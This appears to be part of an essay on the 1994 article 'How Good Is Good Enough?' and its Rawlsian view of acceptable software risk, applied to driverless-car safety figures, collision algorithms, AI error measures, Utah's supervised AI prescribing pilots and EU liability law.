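Direct criticism of "How Good Is Good Enough?" is scarce. The most serious objections come from the wider debate about Rawls, and Harsanyi published his 19 years before the article appeared. Bach cites the article as a rare earlier treatment of good-enough software, but his own standard owes little to Rawls. Powers comes closer to engaging with its argument, asking nearly the same question and considering a Rawlsian answer, but cites only Rawls for that answer, not Collins and colleagues.

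The article's title may have become more widely known than its argument. Taddeo notes that software engineers later used the term "good enough software" often, though not always with the same emphasis. A later title such as Gotterbarn's *Perfection Is Not 'Good Enough'* (2010) is therefore weak evidence of the article's influence.

Nissenbaum's article drew more attention. The 2011 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* relies heavily on the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified: the many people who work on a program, the acceptance of bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. The entry doesn't list Collins and colleagues, and Weckert's anthology of 39 essays doesn't include them. Nissenbaum returned to the barriers decades later in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), written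 with Cooper, Moss and others. Nissenbaum's article may have drawn more attention partly because other writers can use its list of barriers without accepting a theory of justice.

At least one university course appears to have used both articles. The George Washington University slides also include a list of barriers that matches Nissenbaum's, though they credit neither article.

Miller and Taddeo reprinted the article in their anthology, *The Ethics of Information Technologies* (Routledge, 2017), where it appears with Nissenbaum's article in the section on professional ethics and education. In the introduction, Taddeo describes the contents as some of the most influential papers of the past three decades. But Miller co-wrote the article and co-edited the book, so the reprint is better evidence that he valued the article than that it influenced others.

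Miller had already returned to the subject in a 2006 article with Grodzinsky and colleagues. The article based the duty to strive for reliability partly on the developer's relationship with users. People in the penumbra have no such relationship, so on this account they must rely on engineering's general commitment to the public good.

A year later, Loui and Miller asked how a responsible engineer can release software that is likely to fail some day, which is almost the same question as in the 1994 paper "How Good Is Good Enough?". They answered that the engineer should be diligent and candid. They cited an earlier paper by Collins and Miller on ethical decision-making, but not the 1994 paper, and they did not mention Rawls. The closest they came to the veil of ignorance was a version of the Golden Rule, in which you consider whether you would be willing to trade places with someone your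 action affects.

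## What the argument implies for automated systems

In 2010 Miller began leading a joint effort to set out who is morally responsible for computer systems. Philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers started the document, known as "The Rules", at a workshop that March. About 50 people had helped write it by the time Miller described it in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2011). Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) give the five rules in an article of the same name:

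1. People who design, develop or deploy a system are responsible for it and its foreseeable effects, along with those who knowingly use it.
2. Nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people become involved.
3. People who knowingly use a system are responsible for that use.
4. All of them must make a reasonable effort to consider the people and institutions around the system.
5. Those who make, promote or evaluate it must not deceive users about it.

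Grodzinsky and colleagues also use the word "penumbra", but they don't cite "How Good Is Good Enough?". They do cite Nissenbaum's article from the same 1994 issue. The Rules are narrower than the 1994 principles. They assign responsibility for a system but set no limit on the risk it may impose. Their ban on deception protects users, whereas the 1994 publicity test covers everyone affected.

Later writers have applied The Rules to software that learns and acts by itself. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* warns that if companies release agents for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will be because humans chose to do so.

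Automation can change who fills the four roles. The company that runs a driverless taxi may write the software, own the car and operate it, making it provider, buyer and user at once. The passenger only picks a destination, and so belongs in the penumbra, like the airline passengers in the 1994 article. A careful user's duties, such as stopping when something seems wrong, therefore fall mostly on the company.

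### Safer than the average driver

The usual standard for driverless cars is that they should cause less harm per mile, on average, than human drivers do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes the largest such comparison. Its newest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo 2026), cover about 270 million miles. The previous release covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026 and gives a more detailed breakdown.

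| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers (to March 2026) | Waymo (to March 2026) | Reduction | Reduction in newest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | about 863 | about 156 | 82% | 82% |
| Pedestrians | 81 | 6 | 93% | 93% |
| Cyclists | 56 | 9 | 84% | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 84% | 82% |

The baseline is the crash rate of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo takes it from police records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human injury rate, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in the March figures would be about 73%.

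Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its cars had about three crashes involving either, where human drivers would have had 50, but this comparison gives little evidence about deaths alone. By the testing formula, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they have fewer than one per 100 million miles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

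IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. A company that keeps its mileage secret would have trouble passing the publicity test, since nobody outside the company could check a claim that its cars are safer.

Even a correct rate per mile can overstate the benefit to pedestrians if many of the miles carry no passenger. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. If a ride replaces a trip in someone's own car, it can put nearly twice as many miles of traffic on the street. On that assumption, the 93% reduction for pedestrians becomes roughly 86% per mile of passenger travel. That is still a big improvement, but the adjustment would matter more for a company with a smaller safety advantage.

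The choice of baseline also affects people differently. Pedestrians can't choose who drives past them, so it makes sense to compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. But a passenger might otherwise have taken a taxi driven by a sober professional. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with taxi drivers would be informative, but says no suitable public data exist.

### When some road users gain less

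On these figures, pedestrians gain more than the average and cyclists slightly more, so Waymo's results do not show passengers benefiting while people outside the car are put at greater risk. But another company's cars might be less safe for cyclists. Suppose a city has 100,000 car occupants and 2,000 cyclists, and a company must choose between two settings for its software. The second makes the cars leave bicycles more room but causes a few more collisions between cars.

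| Option | Occupants injured | Cyclists injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000 (1%) | 100 (5%) | 1,100 |
| First setting | 200 (0.2%) | 90 (4.5%) | 290 |
| Second setting | 260 (0.26%) | 40 (2%) | 300 |

Both settings make both groups safer than they would be with human drivers, so neither breaks the rule against adding risk, even if one group gains less than the other. If the principle about the least advantaged only forbids making them worse off, the company may choose the first setting. But if it works like Rawls's difference principle, the company must choose the second, which does the most for the people in greatest danger.

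The publicity test supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. With the first setting, the company would have to tell cyclists that it had accepted 50 more injuries among them to spare 60 car occupants, who were already far safer. Being safer than the average human driver is therefore not enough to satisfy the 1994 principles. The company also has to know how each group fares and whether the worst-off group would have fared better under a different design.

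Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, ask nearly the same question as the 1994 title and also reject a single average as the test. They require lower overall risk but also want companies to limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, prevent negligent driving by the computer and follow the industry's safety standards. The negligence requirement adds to the 1994 principles. A car that runs a red light has driven badly even if its fleet has an excellent record, just as a surgeon's good record doesn't excuse operating drunk.

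### Leben's algorithm for crashes

Engineers can also build concern for the worst off into the car's moment-to-moment decisions. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a way to do this for emergencies in which every available action endangers somebody. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then applies maximin to these probabilities. Leben argues that self-interested people in the original position would agree to this rule.

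For example, suppose braking would give a pedestrian a 40% chance of survival and the passenger a 99% chance, while swerving would give the pedestrian a 95% chance and the passenger a 70% chance. The lower chance of survival is 40% if the car brakes and 70% if it swerves, so the car swerves. The algorithm gives no priority to the passenger who paid for the ride.

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. One reason to doubt it involves large groups. Suppose one action gives a single person a 10% chance of survival and leaves ten others unharmed, while the alternative spares that person but gives each of the ten an 11% chance of survival. Maximin requires the second action because the worst-off have a slightly better chance of survival, even though about nine people die on average instead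 of one.

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would have a 92% chance of surviving the first action and a 19% chance of surviving the second, so Harsanyi's method picks the first. Rawls's case for maximin also looks weak here. It relied on people having no sound way to estimate probabilities, but Leben's car begins by estimating them, and it can count the people in front of it. A defender of maximin could still say that the one person has a special claim because they are the worst placed, but the difference between 10% and 11% is a weak reason to accept eight extra deaths.

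The objection still allows a milder priority for the worst off. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built an algorithm with five guiding principles, including reducing risk and giving priority to those who might suffer most in a collision, according to IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*. A car that followed both of these principles could favour a cyclist over a well-protected passenger without sacrificing ten people for a one-point difference.

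Such priorities also matter in ordinary traffic, where Krügel and Uhl (2022) point out that driverless cars distribute risk, for instance by how much room they leave on each side. In their representative survey in Germany, the manoeuvres people preferred differed significantly from those aimed only at avoiding collisions. These choices arise on every trip, so they probably affect more people than the rare emergencies in Leben's examples.

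### AI models and the choice of measure

An AI model's average score also may not show how its errors are spread over repeated use. Two systems might each score 97% on a single try at 1,000 questions. The first has a 3% chance of error on any question each time it is asked, while the second always fails the same 30 questions and gets the rest right. If someone asks each question five times, the first system will answer about 86% of the questions correctly all five times, and the second 97%.

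A user can catch many of the first system's mistakes by asking twice and comparing the answers, but this does not work with the second system because it repeats the same wrong answer. If its 30 bad questions all concern newborns, its errors also affect newborns every time. A score that counts only the questions a system gets right every time is useful to someone who relies on the system repeatedly, but it would rank the second system higher. Protecting the people in the worst position requires a third measure, the error rate for each group the answers affect.

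Test questions may not resemble what people ask in ordinary work, so none of these scores measures how often a system fails there. A buyer would need results from tasks like its own, with some account of how serious the mistakes were.

### Loosening oversight in Utah

One way to get such results is to release a system under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence comes in. Utah does this through agreements that adjust how a rule applies to an AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin.

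*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it only in the first stage.

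If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, then by the testing formula the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to 0.6%. This may be low enough for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild, but it would be far too high for chemotherapy. Restricting the pilot to a few skin treatments limits the worst outcome, the kind of precaution people behind the veil would want.

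The first 100 patients may also include no one from the group most at risk. If one patient in 200 has a rare condition that makes the usual treatment unsuitable, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 100 has it. A state that wanted to protect these patients would have to look for them, or keep the AI from treating them until it had evidence.

Another Utah pilot ties its stages to results as well as to numbers of cases. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions, to have a physician review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy. Agreement between the AI and the physician must exceed 98%. The next 1,000 requests get an intensive review afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. Legion then moves to monthly random samples. The AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects dangers such as suicidality or pregnancy, or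 if the patient asks.

These thresholds allow more error than they may seem to. Four disagreements in 250 would pass the first stage, but a system with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4% could produce four or fewer about one time in 20. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because the physician and the AI can make the same mistake or disagree about two equally good treatments.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This public exchange helps with the publicity test but does not settle whether the state's approach passes, because patients have the most at stake and need to know which stage of review applies when the AI prescribes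 for them.

### Two European laws

The European Union has dealt with acceptable risk and with compensation in separate laws. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, must identify foreseeable dangers and reduce them. They must then judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency triage.

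The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and for most such uses the provider judges the risk without an outside assessor. The party that profits from releasing the system therefore decides whether it is good enough, subject to checks by the authorities. But the provider must consider possible harm to children and other vulnerable groups, which resembles the 1994 paper's emphasis on the least advantaged. It must also tell the organisation deploying the system, usually the buyer, how accurate the system is and what risks are known.

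The penumbra benefits from these precautions but has less power to enforce them. A patient can complain to the authorities, but the Act gives no right to compensation for injury. It also leaves driverless cars largely to separate vehicle law, so its residual-risk requirement does not apply to them directly.

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 deals with compensation and covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't avoid liability through a disclaimer in its contract.

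This protects people in the penumbra as much as it protects buyers and users who are private individuals. A cyclist hit by a defective driverless car could claim against the manufacturer without having dealt with it. The manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that its cars crash less often than human drivers, because the court would ask whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

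The directive comes close to Nissenbaum's proposal for strict liability, but it exempts providers of free, open-source software if they supply it outside any commercial activity. This exemption removes much of the danger that volunteers will withdraw useful programs. A company can also generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The directive gives businesses no compensation, so it would not have helped the hotels and airlines that lost a day's trade when AT&T's network failed.
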